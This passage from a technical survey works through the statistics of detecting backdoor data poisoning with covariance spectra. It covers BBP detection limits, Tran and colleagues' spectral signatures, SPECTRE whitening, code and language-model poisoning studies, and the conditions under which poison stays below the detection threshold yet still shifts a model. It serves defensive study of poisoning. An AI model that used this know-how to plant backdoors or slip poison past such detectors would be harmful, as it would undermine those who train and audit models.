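When a test finds no poison, a useful report also gives the smallest separation the test could have detected, because the test would catch a faint shift in some datasets and miss even a large one in others. The analyst rarely knows the poisoned fraction ε, so the report gives this limit for each plausible value. For the worked case, with a 1% false-alarm rate and 95% power, the predicted limits are as follows.

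| Poisoned fraction | Poison count | Threshold separation | Detection limit with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 10.0σ | 12.4σ |
| 1% | 20 | 7.1σ | 8.8σ |
| 5% | 100 | 3.2σ | 4.0σ |
| 10% | 200 | 2.4σ | 2.9σ |

If the largest eigenvalue were 2.24, the analyst could write: "We found no eigenvalue above 2.278σ² in 2,000 samples of this 500-dimensional layer. If the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, the test would have flagged a group of 100 samples shifted by 4.0σ about 95% of the time. It could have missed a smaller shift, or the same shift in fewer samples." The report should also give the estimate of σ² and the method used to obtain it, so that readers can convert the limit into the units of the representation.

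An analyst who tests several layers needs a separate limit for each, because p, σ² and the separation differ between layers. Dividing the false-alarm rate among the tests raises each cutoff, so the analyst then has to recalculate the limits from the higher cutoffs.

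## Measurements from poisoned networks, and clean data with structure of its own

The detection limits calculated so far assume that clean data vary equally in every direction. Clean representations from real networks vary more in some directions than in others, so a spike has to stand out from that variation.

### The first spectral experiments

Tran and colleagues introduced the covariance test for backdoors in 2018. They took images from one CIFAR-10 class, marked each with either a single pixel, an X or an L, and relabeled them as a second class, the target. The target class held 5,000 clean images and either 250 or 500 marked ones. They trained a ResNet, a standard type of image classifier, on the mixture and recorded each image's representation at a layer near the output.

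They scored each image by its squared projection onto the top eigenvector of its class's covariance matrix, deleted the highest-scoring images and retrained the network. They deleted 1.5 times as many images as they assumed were poisoned.

They ran 18 attacks at each rate. With 500 marked images, the deletion left at most 7 of them in any attack, and none in 11 attacks. With 250, it left none in 9 attacks but 57 in the worst one. Even in that attack, the retrained network put triggered images in the target class about as rarely as a network trained on clean data did. The two networks' rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points in any attack.

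### Checking the spike formula against their measurements

Tran and colleagues published the leading singular values and the distance the poison moved the class mean for two of these attacks. One added marked planes to the birds, and the other added marked cars to the cats. Since the mean moves by ε‖Δ‖, these numbers are enough to test the spike formula.

| Quantity | Birds with planes | Cats with cars |
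|---|---|---|
| Movement of the mean, ε‖Δ‖ | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Separation ‖Δ‖ | 68 | 81 |
| Calculated spike, ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² | 384 | 539 |
| Largest eigenvalue, clean images only | 285 | 207 |
| Largest eigenvalue with the poison | 473 | 645 |
| Remainder after subtracting the spike | 90 | 106 |

As before, the calculation assumes that 500 of the 5,500 images are poisoned. It also assumes that the singular values are those of the centred data matrix, so that squaring them and dividing by the number of images gives the covariance eigenvalues. Tran and colleagues, however, describe the reported values as singular values of the covariance matrix.

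Both assumptions can be checked. With 250 poisoned images, the same shifts in the mean would imply spikes of 767 and 1,078. The largest eigenvalues would then be only 496 and 676, smaller than the spikes, which is impossible because no direction can have more variance than the largest eigenvalue. If the published values were already eigenvalues, the marked cars would need a variance of at least 4,600 in some direction, more than four times the clean cats' maximum.

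The remainder should be the variance within the two groups along Δ. Values of 90 and 106 are plausible, since the third-largest clean eigenvalues are 187 for birds and 154 for cats. This is a fairly weak test, because many other values would have been plausible too.

The other singular values give better evidence. The two largest for clean birds are 1,194 and 1,116, and the second and third in the poisoned class are 1,207 and 1,130. For cats, the clean values are 1,017 and 892, and the corresponding poisoned values are 1,031 and 914. The poison therefore added a new direction at the top and moved the existing ones down a place, with their singular values almost unchanged. A rank-one spike does this if Δ is nearly perpendicular to the leading clean directions.

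### The spike competes with large clean eigenvalues

The clean birds have an eigenvalue of 285, far above the edge the equal-variance formula gives. Hayase and colleagues used nearly the same network, whose representation has 4,096 dimensions, and plotted representation vectors with lengths of roughly 40 to 100. This implies an average variance per dimension of at most about 2.4 (100²/4,096), which with 5,500 samples puts the bulk edge at 8.5 or lower. An analyst who used this edge to test for poison would wrongly flag the clean birds.

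The equal-variance formula also gives a detection limit that is much too low. With an average variance of 2.4, it requires a spike of only about 2. For Δ to become the top direction among the birds, the spike plus the ordinary variance of 90 along Δ must exceed the largest clean eigenvalue, which falls to 259 when clean images make up 10/11 of the class. The spike must therefore be at least about 170, which is about 80 times the equal-variance figure and corresponds to a separation about nine times as large.

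A version of the threshold for unequal clean variances does exist, in the companion work by Bai and Yao. Let α be the total variance along Δ, including the spike, and let λ stand for the clean variance in each of the p directions. If α is larger than every λ, the poison produces an outlier above the bulk when

(p/n) × average of (λ/(α−λ))² < 1.

If every λ equals σ², this reduces to θ > √γ. Suppose instead that there are four samples per dimension, and that half the directions have variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5. The average variance is still 1, but α must exceed 2.03 instead of 1.5. If Δ lies among the low-variance directions, the poison has to add a variance of 1.53, about three times the 0.5 it would need if all directions had equal variance.

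This formula requires the clean variances, which an analyst with only the poisoned dataset doesn't know. It also doesn't identify the poison. A few very large clean variances barely affect an average over thousands of directions, but each produces an outlier. The analyst may see ten eigenvalues above the bulk and be unable to tell from their sizes whether one comes from poison.

### A sufficient condition is not a detection limit

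Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which their method works. Let σ² now be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction, and let ε be less than one half. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cutoff on the projection separates the groups well. Less than a share ε of the clean samples lies beyond the cutoff, and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples falls short of it.

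The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many samples can lie far from their own group's mean, whatever the distribution. In terms of spike strength, the condition is θ ≥ 6(1−ε), or nearly 6 when poison is rare. The BBP condition for 5,500 samples in 4,096 dimensions is θ > 0.86.

The lemma is about sorting individual samples, not about whether an eigenvalue leaves the bulk, and it assumes unlimited data. Its finite-sample version replaces the 6 with 10 and requires at least a constant times p·log(n)/ε samples. Even if that constant were 1, one CIFAR-10 class would need nearly 400,000 images.

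Neither measured attack satisfies even the weaker condition, if σ² is the largest clean eigenvalue.

| Attack | Measured ‖Δ‖² | Required, unlimited data | Required, finite sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with planes | 4,600 | 18,800 | 31,400 |
| Cats with cars | 6,500 | 13,700 | 22,800 |

The birds miss the unlimited-data condition by a factor of about four, and the cats by about two. Yet removal worked in what appear to be the same two attacks, leaving 7 of the 500 marked planes and none of the marked cars. Anyone using the lemma as a detection limit would have wrongly concluded that both attacks were undetectable. For these representations, the equal-variance BBP condition is far too lenient and the lemma is too strict. The useful comparison is between the spike and the leading clean eigenvalues.

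### Fewer poisoned images, and why SPECTRE whitens first

With fewer poisoned images, the spike shrinks but the clean eigenvalues hardly change. For the birds, 250 marked planes at the same separation would give a total variance of about 300 along Δ, just above the largest clean contribution of 272. With 125, the total would be about 200 and the poison would rank third. A network trained on fewer marked images may also separate them less, which would shrink the spike further.

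Hayase and colleagues measured such a decline with single-pixel attacks that labelled trucks as deer. They compared the method of Tran and colleagues with their own defence, SPECTRE. Each method deleted 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had added.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Poison removed using top direction | Attack success after that removal | Poison removed by SPECTRE |
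|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 52% | 59 |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |

With 125 poisoned images, the older method deleted only clean ones, and the attack on the retrained network became more successful. The backdoor still worked at poison counts where the top direction no longer revealed it. Results also varied across nine other pairs of source and target class. With 500 poisoned images in each pair, the older method removed between 195 and 491 of them.

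SPECTRE first whitens the data, which means rescaling them so that the clean part has variance 1 in every direction. The spike is then measured against the clean variance along Δ rather than the largest clean variance in any direction. In the bird data, this raises the relevant ratio from about 1.3 (384/285) to at least 4.3 (384/90). Whitening helps most when the poison lies in a direction where clean data vary little.

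Whitening requires an estimate of the clean covariance. The covariance of the full dataset includes the spike, so whitening with it flattens the spike too. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimate, designed to change little when a small share of the samples is corrupt. In a separate comparison on the attack with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE's scoring removed none of them without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 after whitening with the robust estimate.

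The robust estimate needs on the order of p²/ε² samples. With 4,096 dimensions, p² alone is nearly 17 million, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto a much smaller number of leading directions. The projection can discard a weak shift before whitening amplifies it.

A later study, *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, gave this approach a theoretical basis. If the clean and poisoned groups are both Gaussian and far enough apart, the filter reduces the poisoned share from ε to a higher power of ε. Real representations may not meet these assumptions.

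An independent comparison was much less favourable to SPECTRE. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran the published SPECTRE code and their own version of the older method on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. In one attack that poisoned 1.5% of the data, the network classified 50% of triggered images correctly with no defence, 45% after SPECTRE and 78% after the older method. The older method also did better in the other five settings where they report both. The network and the attacks differed from those of Hayase and colleagues, and either difference could explain the disagreement. An analyst should therefore test SPECTRE with injected poison before relying on a negative result from it.

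An attacker can also reduce the shift itself. *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied a "hidden trigger" attack on traffic-sign images, in which the attacker chooses poisoned images that look like the target class but have representations close to those of triggered images from the source class. The poisoned and clean groups overlapped heavily in the top two principal components. Even a classifier trained with the true poison labels was only 68% to 77% accurate on three pairs of groups. With this much overlap, a linear score can't reliably separate poisoned from clean images, but the covariance spectrum could still contain a spike.

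### Extreme samples and repeated ones

A single clean sample can produce an outlier too. Suppose the noise has variance σ² in every direction, and one sample at distance R from the mean appears k times in the dataset. The copies add about kR²/n to the variance along their own direction. This plays the same role as a spike calculated from measured group means, so there is an outlier if

kR²/n > σ²(√γ + γ).

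For an ordinary sample, R² is close to pσ², and the condition becomes **k > 1 + √(n/p)**. With 2,000 samples in 500 dimensions, an ordinary sample produces an outlier if it appears more than three times. Four copies give a predicted eigenvalue of 2.33σ², above the 1% cutoff of 2.278σ² calculated earlier for this dataset size. Near-duplicates cause almost the same problem. The same notice may appear on many web pages, so an analyst of web text should remove duplicates first.

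A sample that appears only once can have the same effect if it is far enough from the mean. In the same dataset, it must be √3, or about 1.7, times as far away as a typical sample. Gaussian data in 500 dimensions almost never contain such a sample, since distances from the mean vary by only about 3%. Heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are much more common, may contain many.

Projections onto the top eigenvector help distinguish these cases. One extreme sample gives one very large projection, and exact copies give several identical ones. A poisoned group gives a cluster of similar but unequal projections. The analyst should look at the samples with the largest projections before concluding anything from the eigenvalue.

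Heavy tails also interfere with whitening. Hayase and colleagues suggest that clean data are heavy-tailed in some of the lower-variance directions, which distorts the robust covariance estimate if SPECTRE keeps too many directions. Against one attack with 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE worked only with about 55 directions or fewer. Against a weaker attack, with 31 poisoned images and two trigger pixels, it needed at least 85. No fixed number worked for both, so SPECTRE chooses the number for each dataset.

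### Harmless groups that make the same spike

The size of the spike depends on a group's share of the data and its mean shift Δ, whatever caused the shift. If 2% of the cats in a dataset wear hats, and the network represents hats, those cats add 0.02 × 0.98 × ‖Δ‖² to the variance along the hat direction. An attacker's images with the same share and shift would add the same amount.

Khaddaj and colleagues used hats to show how little may distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted generated images of hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained network then tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had hats. Even when a network was trained on the unmodified dataset, adding a tennis ball to an image could make the network classify it as "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images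 made networks more likely to answer "deer".

They conclude that detecting backdoors is impossible without assumptions about the clean data or the attack. The covariance test assumes that no harmless group produces as large a spike as the poison. This may be reasonable for a narrow class of similar photographs, but it is much less reasonable for a language model's training text, which mixes languages, formats and subjects.

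Tran and colleagues tested one mixed class by merging cats and dogs into "pets" and adding marked cars. A harmless split into equal halves gives the largest possible ε(1−ε), one quarter, so poison that makes up 4.8% of the class must be about 2.3 times as far from the pets as cats are from dogs to produce an equal spike. The method nevertheless removed all the marked cars in each of four attacks, at both poison rates, probably because training a network to output "pets" does little to separate cats from dogs in its representation. The result is encouraging for classes that the network learns to treat as one, but a general-purpose language model's representation has to keep many such distinctions.

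Comparing classes can help show what is normal. Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, applied the two-group model to input gradients, which describe how the network's error changes with each pixel. They projected the gradients onto the top singular vector and split each class into two clusters. In all 18 CIFAR-10 experiments, the clusters were furthest apart in the poisoned class. Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE's average scores across classes and identified the target class in every attack that succeeded on more than a third of triggered images.

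These comparisons locate the poisoned class when there is one. But a clean dataset also has a class with the highest score, so the analyst still needs a cutoff, and a class with an unusual but harmless group of examples could exceed it.

In Chan and Ong's supporting theorem, the poison direction is the top eigenvector whenever the poisoned share and the shift are both greater than zero. This is true for unlimited data with equal noise variance, but with finite samples there is a threshold. For 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 pixel values, the BBP condition requires a spike strength above 0.78, even with equal noise variance.

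### Language and code models

Recent tests on language models mostly measure how well a method filters out individual poisoned samples, so they give only indirect evidence about the threshold. They do show how much structure clean text and code have.

In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on question-answering data with 10% poison. One of the defences they tested, CUBE, clusters the model's hidden states, its internal representations of the text. On the WebQA dataset, CUBE caught every poisoned sample in four different attacks, including one whose trigger was a biblical writing style. But its F1 score, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, was only 49% to 53%. With all the poison caught, that score implies CUBE flagged about two clean samples for every poisoned one. Many clean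 samples therefore stood apart in the representation along with the poisoned ones.

Experiments on code models give more direct evidence that the poison's direction can rank below clean directions. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned Python functions so that a model would describe any function containing the trigger with one fixed sentence. Without a defence, every attack succeeded on all triggered inputs. Le and colleagues then scored samples by their projections onto several leading singular vectors, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 15%, and retrained.

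| Poisoned fraction | Attack success using 1 to 3 vectors | Attack success using 10 to 50 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 11% |
| 5% | 76% | 82% |
| 10% | 90% | 92% |

At 1% poison, the three strongest directions apparently contained little of the shift, and the next several contained much more. One would expect this if the strongest directions describe ordinary differences between programs.

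Removing 15% of the data leaves a wide margin for error when 1% is poisoned but very little when 10% is, and a few remaining poisoned samples may be enough to preserve the backdoor. The poor results at 5% and 10% therefore don't mean that more poison is harder to see. At those rates, the share of poison removed had almost no correlation with the defence's success. The small advantage of using fewer vectors is well within the statistical uncertainty.

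Le and colleagues repeated the test at 1% poison on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer code model. When they used 50 vectors instead of 10 and made other adjustments, attack success fell from 25% to 12.5% for triggers adapted to each program and from 100% to 50% for randomly generated ones, but stayed at 100% for a fixed trigger. They chose these settings using knowledge of the attack that a real defender would not have.

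Some poison may produce almost no shift in the chosen representation. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) studied models that write code from a description. The attacker replaced secure code with insecure code that does the same job and left the descriptions unchanged, so there was no trigger. With 20% of the data poisoned, the spectral method did best on CodeT5+, where it detected a quarter of the poisoned samples, and half of the samples it flagged were clean. On CodeBERT, an older model, only 3% of the flagged samples were poisoned, far fewer than random selection would give. The method also flagged about 10% of the samples when the data contained no poison.

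These results are less surprising because Improta took the representation from the encoder, which reads the description, while the attacker had changed only the code. Any shift in that representation would have to come mainly from differences between the descriptions the attacker selected and the rest. Collecting more samples would lower the detection threshold but would not create a shift that the representation lacks. For this attack, a representation that depends on both the code and the description would be a better choice.

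## Tests that can find poison when the top eigenvalue cannot

Poison below the BBP threshold leaves no outlier eigenvalue, but another test might still find it, depending on how unequal the two groups are and what the analyst knows about the clean data and the shift.

### Two groups of equal size

Wu and Xu (2018), in *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures*, distinguish strong from weak detection. Strong detection means that a test's false-alarm rate and miss rate both go to zero as the dataset grows. Weak detection only requires the two rates to add up to less than one, which is their total for a test that ignores the data.

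Banks and Moore proved that no test can achieve strong detection below the BBP threshold for two equal groups with Gaussian noise and a shift in a random, unknown direction. The proof uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under the poisoned model than under the clean one. If the average square of this ratio over clean datasets stays bounded as the datasets grow, then any test result that is rare on clean data is also rare on poisoned data, so no test can reliably tell the two apart.

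For the data matrix Y = G + √(nθ)vuᵀ, that average square equals the average of

exp(nθ(v·v′)(u·u′)),

where v′ and u′ are a second, independent draw of the direction and the labels. With a random direction and equal groups, v·v′ behaves like g/√p and u·u′ like h/√n, where g and h are independent standard normal numbers. The exponent becomes (θ/√γ)gh, and the average is 1/√(1−θ²/γ), which is finite only if θ < √γ. (A full proof also has to control the rare draws in which the overlaps are large.) So for equal groups, the geneticists' conjecture that no method could do better is correct, if "better" means strong detection.

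Sorting the samples into groups better than chance becomes possible at the same point. Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues found this with non-rigorous methods from statistical physics in *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering* (2016). *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering* (2024) reports that efficient methods do as well as any method for two groups with equal noise in all directions, in any number of dimensions.

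With many equal groups, however, detection is possible below the spectral threshold. When there are as many samples as dimensions, Lesieur and colleagues' formula gives this result for seven or more groups, and Banks and Moore proved it for 26 or more.

### What the other eigenvalues reveal

Weak detection is possible below the threshold. *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2013) studies tests that use all the eigenvalues of the sample covariance. A weak spike shifts the eigenvalues as a whole slightly away from the Marchenko–Pastur law, even though the largest one stays at the bulk edge. The paper's formulas give the following detection rates for large datasets at a 5% false-alarm rate.

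| Spike strength, as a share of the threshold | Top eigenvalue | John's test | Best test, σ² unknown | Best test, σ² known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| 99% | 5% | 12% | 33% | 40% |

John's test (1971) measures how unequal the eigenvalues are overall. Below the threshold, the top eigenvalue flags poisoned datasets no more often than clean ones. The best test does better, but even at 99% of the threshold it misses most poisoned datasets. Onatski and colleagues call the threshold's usual name, "impossibility threshold", "overly pessimistic". Their criticism is fair, but the best test's advantage matters only close to the threshold.

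Knowing σ² adds power because the poison slightly raises the total variance, but this power is hard to get in practice. With 2,000 samples in 500 dimensions, the average variance of clean data fluctuates by only 0.14%, so the analyst would have to know σ² at least that precisely. All these tests also check whether the noise is equal in every direction, so even clean representations from real networks would fail them.

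El Alaoui and Jordan (2018), in *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model*, asked how well any test could do, including tests that look at more than the eigenvalues. For equal groups and a shift of the same size in every coordinate, the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is

erfc(¼√(−log(1−θ²/γ))),

where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from one to zero. At 90% of the threshold the sum is 0.65. The best test would therefore misjudge about 32% of clean datasets and 32% of poisoned ones. This agrees with the last column of the table, so in this case the eigenvalues already contain all the usable evidence.

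The proof covers a much smaller range when the groups are unequal. For 5% poison, it stops at about 5% of the BBP threshold. El Alaoui and Jordan conjecture that the formula holds wherever strong detection is impossible, but for unequal groups that region can end below the BBP threshold.

### Unequal groups: detection that is possible in principle

*Fundamental limits of low-rank matrix estimation* (Miolane, 2017) proves a formula for the best possible accuracy in estimating the poison's contribution to the data. The formula holds for any distribution of labels, including those where poison is rare. It involves q, the overlap between the estimated and true labels, which is zero if the estimate is worthless.

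The same equations describe approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm that alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the direction. *Constrained Low-rank Matrix Estimation* (2017) gives the rule by which its overlap changes from one round to the next. When q is small, each round multiplies it by about θ²/γ. Below the BBP threshold this factor is less than one, so an algorithm that starts with almost no information loses what it has. At the threshold the factor is exactly one, and the next term in the expansion decides what happens:

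new q ≈ q + (S²/2 − 1 − 1/√γ)q².

Here S is the skewness of the labels, with S² = 1/(ε(1−ε)) − 4. It is zero for equal groups and large for rare poison. If the bracket is negative, useful estimates appear only above the threshold and improve gradually from zero. If it is positive, a good estimate already exists somewhat below the threshold, although the algorithm can't reach it from a blank start. The bracket is positive when

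**ε(1−ε) < 1/(6 + 2/√γ).**

With four samples per dimension, this means a poisoned fraction below about 11%. With one sample per dimension the limit is 15%, and with a hundred it is 4%. The worked case has 5% poison and 2,000 samples in 500 dimensions, so there is a range of separations below the BBP threshold where detection is possible in principle. El Alaoui and Jordan explain that the likelihood ratio reliably separates poisoned from clean datasets in such a range. They describe a similar range for a shift confined to about 4% of the coordinates.

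Computing that likelihood ratio means summing over every possible set of poisoned samples. Miolane reports a conjecture, for a closely related problem with rare labels, that no efficient algorithm can succeed in that range. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the dataset's size.

An exhaustive search is one concrete test that can succeed below the threshold. The analyst averages every group of k samples and looks for an average unusually far from the overall mean. There are at most (en/k)ᵏ such groups, where e ≈ 2.718. Allowing for the most extreme of them by chance, the search works if

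‖Δ‖² > 2σ²(√(pL/k) + L), where L = log(en/k).

For 10 poisoned samples among 10,000 in 4,096 dimensions, this requires a separation of about 11σ, while the BBP threshold is 25σ. But there are about 3 × 10³³ groups of ten. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need almost 90 million years.

### Sample lengths and inner products

When poison is very rare, two cheap tests also beat the top eigenvalue. One looks for a sample unusually far from the mean. The squared distance of a clean sample from the mean averages pσ² and has a standard deviation of σ²√(2p). The largest of n such values lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, which is an excess of 2σ²√(p·log n). (Logarithms here are natural.) A shift adds about ‖Δ‖² to a poisoned sample's squared distance, so a typical poisoned sample is farther out than every clean one if

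**‖Δ‖² > 2σ²√(p·log n).**

The other test compares samples in pairs. After centring, the inner product of two clean samples averages about zero, with a standard deviation of σ²√p. For two poisoned samples it averages about ‖Δ‖². The largest inner product among about n²/2 clean pairs is again about 2σ²√(p·log n), so the two tests need the same separation.

Neither limit depends on the poison count k, as long as there is one poisoned sample for the length test or two for the pairwise test. For rare poison, the top eigenvalue needs ‖Δ‖² to exceed σ²√(pn)/k. The simple tests need less if

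**k < √n / (2√(log n)).**

The crossover does not depend on the dimension. It is at about 16 poisoned samples in a dataset of 10,000, and about 130 in a dataset of a million. This rule somewhat understates the power of the simple tests, because the longest of several poisoned samples is longer than a typical one. With 10 poisoned samples in 10,000 and 4,096 dimensions, the longest should stand out at a separation of about 14σ, while a typical one needs about 20σ.

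Adding clean data, which hides a fixed number of poisoned samples from the top eigenvalue, hardly affects the simple tests. For 250 poisoned samples in 4,096 dimensions, the separations needed are:

| Samples n | Top eigenvalue | Length or pairwise test |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.0σ | 21σ |
| 10,000,000 | 28σ | 23σ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 90σ | 24σ |

When an attacker may have placed a few hundred documents in a very large text collection, an analyst therefore has reason to look at individual samples and pairs as well as the spectrum. Comparing every pair among a billion samples would take a lot of computation, but measuring every sample's length would not.

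### Is there an efficient test in between?

To detect 10 poisoned samples in 10,000, exhaustive search needs a shift of 11σ and the simple tests need up to 20σ. Clustering results from Jin and colleagues suggest that efficient methods can't close much of this gap. They studied two equal groups that differ in only a few measurements. Swapping samples and measurements turns that problem into a dataset with a few poisoned samples, a shift of equal size in every coordinate, and a known clean mean.

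In that setting, with fewer dimensions than samples, Jin and colleagues switch from ordinary PCA to selecting samples first when k falls below about √n. For k between √n and √(pn), PCA needs ‖Δ‖² of order σ²√(pn)/k to recover the shift's direction. For smaller k, except the very smallest, selecting samples by length first needs ‖Δ‖² of order σ²√p, up to logarithmic factors. They conjecture that no efficient method does better in the PCA range, and for smaller k they have stronger evidence, based on the planted clique problem.

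The planted clique problem is to find a clique, a set of points that are all connected to one another, hidden in a random network of n points. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) explains that the clique can in principle be found once it has more than about 2·log₂n points, but that known efficient methods need about √n. For n = 10,000, these sizes are about 27 and 100. If no efficient method can find cliques smaller than about √n, none can reliably detect a small poisoned group whose shift is much weaker than the length test requires.

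Decades of failed attempts support that assumption, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Recent work still relies on similar unproved assumptions. For example, *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) derives its gap for cliques hidden in Gaussian noise from a conjecture. An analyst can therefore say that no known practical test would have found such poison, but cannot rule out an undiscovered one.

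### When the noise is not equal

The length test depends heavily on every sample having the same noise variance. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared lengths of clean Gaussian samples have a standard deviation of only 2.2% of their mean. A harmless sample with 10% more noise variance than the rest would have a squared length about 4.5 standard deviations above that mean, enough to look like poison in a dataset of 10,000.

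The pairwise test tolerates this much better. If a sample has 10% more noise variance, its inner products with other samples spread only about 5% more widely and still average zero. Abbe, Fan and Wang (2022), in *An ℓp theory of PCA and spectral clustering*, use the same idea to improve PCA. They take the matrix of inner products between all samples, replace its diagonal (the squared lengths) with zeros, and compute its eigenvectors. They proved that this handles noise that differs between samples better than ordinary PCA does. But near-duplicates can set off the pairwise test too, because their inner products are very large.

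Both tests are less reliable when the noise differs between directions. Among the clean CIFAR-10 birds discussed earlier, the largest eigenvalue was 285. If the data were Gaussian, the most extreme of 5,000 birds would lie about 3.7 standard deviations out in that direction, which alone would add about 3,900 to its squared length. The shift of the marked planes had a squared length ‖Δ‖² of 4,600. Some ordinary birds would therefore have been hard to tell from the poison by length, even though the poison's shift produced the largest eigenvalue in the class.

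Whitening would help, but it requires the clean covariance. Without it, efficient methods can need far more samples than are needed in principle, even for two equal groups. *Clustering a Mixture of Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* (2021) considers a shift that is large compared with the noise along its own direction but not compared with the noise in the noisiest direction. In p dimensions, roughly p samples are then enough in principle, but the paper's efficient method needs roughly p², or 17 million for 4,096 dimensions. The paper conjectures that every efficient method needs roughly p² samples, and shows that a broad family of them fails with fewer. The result that no test beats the top eigenvalue by much for equal groups therefore applies only when the clean covariance is known.

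### Knowing the direction or the clean mean

Much of the difficulty so far comes from searching over all directions in p dimensions. An analyst who suspects a particular trigger can avoid this search. They can estimate Δ's direction by averaging the trigger's effect on the representations of clean inputs, as Ahlers and colleagues did. They then project each sample onto that direction, which reduces it to a single number.

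If the clean mean is also known, the analyst can test whether the average projection has moved. Poison moves it by ε‖Δ‖, and its standard error is σ/√n. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate and 95% power needs a movement of about four standard errors:

**ε‖Δ‖√n > 4σ.**

The separation needed for detection does not depend on the dimension. With 5% poison in 10,000 samples, a separation of 0.8σ is enough, whether the representation has 50 dimensions or 50,000.

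The direction can be approximate. If the estimate is off by an angle φ, the projected separation is ‖Δ‖cosφ, so an error of 60° halves it. Testing many candidate triggers raises the cutoff only modestly. With 1,000 candidates and a 1% false-alarm rate overall, it rises from 2.3 standard errors to 4.3.

An accurate clean mean is the easier requirement to violate. In the example, the poison moves the average by only 0.04σ, so a harmless difference of that size between the means of the reference data and the dataset would trigger the test. The reference dataset must also be large. If the analyst estimates the clean mean from 1,000 trusted samples, the standard error more than triples and the separation needed rises from 0.8σ to about 2.7σ.

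An analyst who knows the poison's direction but not the clean mean can check whether the variance along that direction is too high, or whether any single point's projection onto it is extreme. If the analyst instead knows the clean mean but not the direction, they can measure the squared distance between the dataset's mean and the clean mean. Sampling noise contributes about pσ²/n to that squared distance, with a standard deviation of σ²√(2p)/n. The poison adds ε²‖Δ‖², which must be large relative to that standard deviation to be detected, so this test depends on p.

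### All the tests on one dataset

The table gives the separation each test needs with 10,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions, for 10 and 500 poisoned samples. It assumes Gaussian noise with a known variance, equal in all directions. The rows for tests of means and variances include the margin of four standard errors. The other rows show where the signal reaches the largest value expected from noise, so in practice those tests need somewhat more separation.

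| Test | Extra knowledge needed | 10 poisoned (0.1%) | 500 poisoned (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | none | 25σ | 3.7σ |
| Sample lengths or inner products | none | 20σ | 20σ |
| Search over all groups of k samples (not feasible) | poison count | 11σ | 4.4σ |
| Distance between means | clean mean | 190σ | 3.8σ |
| Variance along Δ | direction | 7.5σ | 1.1σ |
| Most extreme projection | direction | 4.3σ | 4.3σ |
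| Average projection | direction and clean mean | 40σ | 0.8σ |

The search does worse than the top eigenvalue at 5% because its formula gives only a sufficient condition, which is loose when there are many groups to search.

Knowing the direction helps far more than switching between tests that don't use it. For 10 poisoned samples, it lowers the required separation from 20σ to 4.3σ. The clean mean is almost useless with so few poisoned samples, because averaging over 10,000 samples dilutes the shift a thousandfold. For 500 poisoned samples, the average projection is the most sensitive test.

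An analyst with no extra knowledge can run the eigenvalue, length and pairwise tests together, since the length and pairwise tests may detect rare poison and the eigenvalue test may detect more common poison. Giving each test a third of the total false-alarm rate raises the cutoffs only slightly.

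## Whether poison below the threshold can still change the model

Poison can affect a model without leaving a visible spike in the covariance spectrum, because training uses information that the covariance matrix leaves out, above all the labels. In a simple regression, poison far below the BBP threshold does little, but poison just below it already has a substantial effect. In language models, the visibility of the poison may not be even a rough guide to its effect.

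### The same product sets the effect and the spike

Granziol and Flynn calculated how poison changes a linear regression. Their clean inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Half are labelled +1 and half −1, independently of the input, so a model trained on clean data has nothing to learn. The attacker takes a fraction ε of the samples, all originally labelled −1, shifts them by Δ and relabels them +1. Granziol and Flynn measure the attack's effect as the trained model's average output for a new input shifted by Δ.

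With plenty of data and no penalty on large weights, the weight vector β solves

(average of xxᵀ)β = average of (label × x).

The matrix on the left is I + εΔΔᵀ. On the right, the clean samples cancel out and the poisoned ones contribute εΔ. Hence β = εΔ/(1+ε‖Δ‖²), and the average output for a triggered input is

**β·Δ = ε‖Δ‖²/(1+ε‖Δ‖²).**

The product ε‖Δ‖² is the spike strength for uncentred data. When poison is rare it nearly equals θ, so the effect is about θ/(1+θ).

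Granziol and Flynn give twice this value. In their proof, they write the new labels as the original labels plus 2 for each flipped label, then drop the original labels because they balance. But the poisoned samples all started at −1, so the original labels still contribute −εΔ, and including this term halves the result. Their formula would also let the average output approach 2, although no training label exceeds 1. The corrected formula holds whenever there are more samples than dimensions. Their formula for the variance of the output needs no correction.

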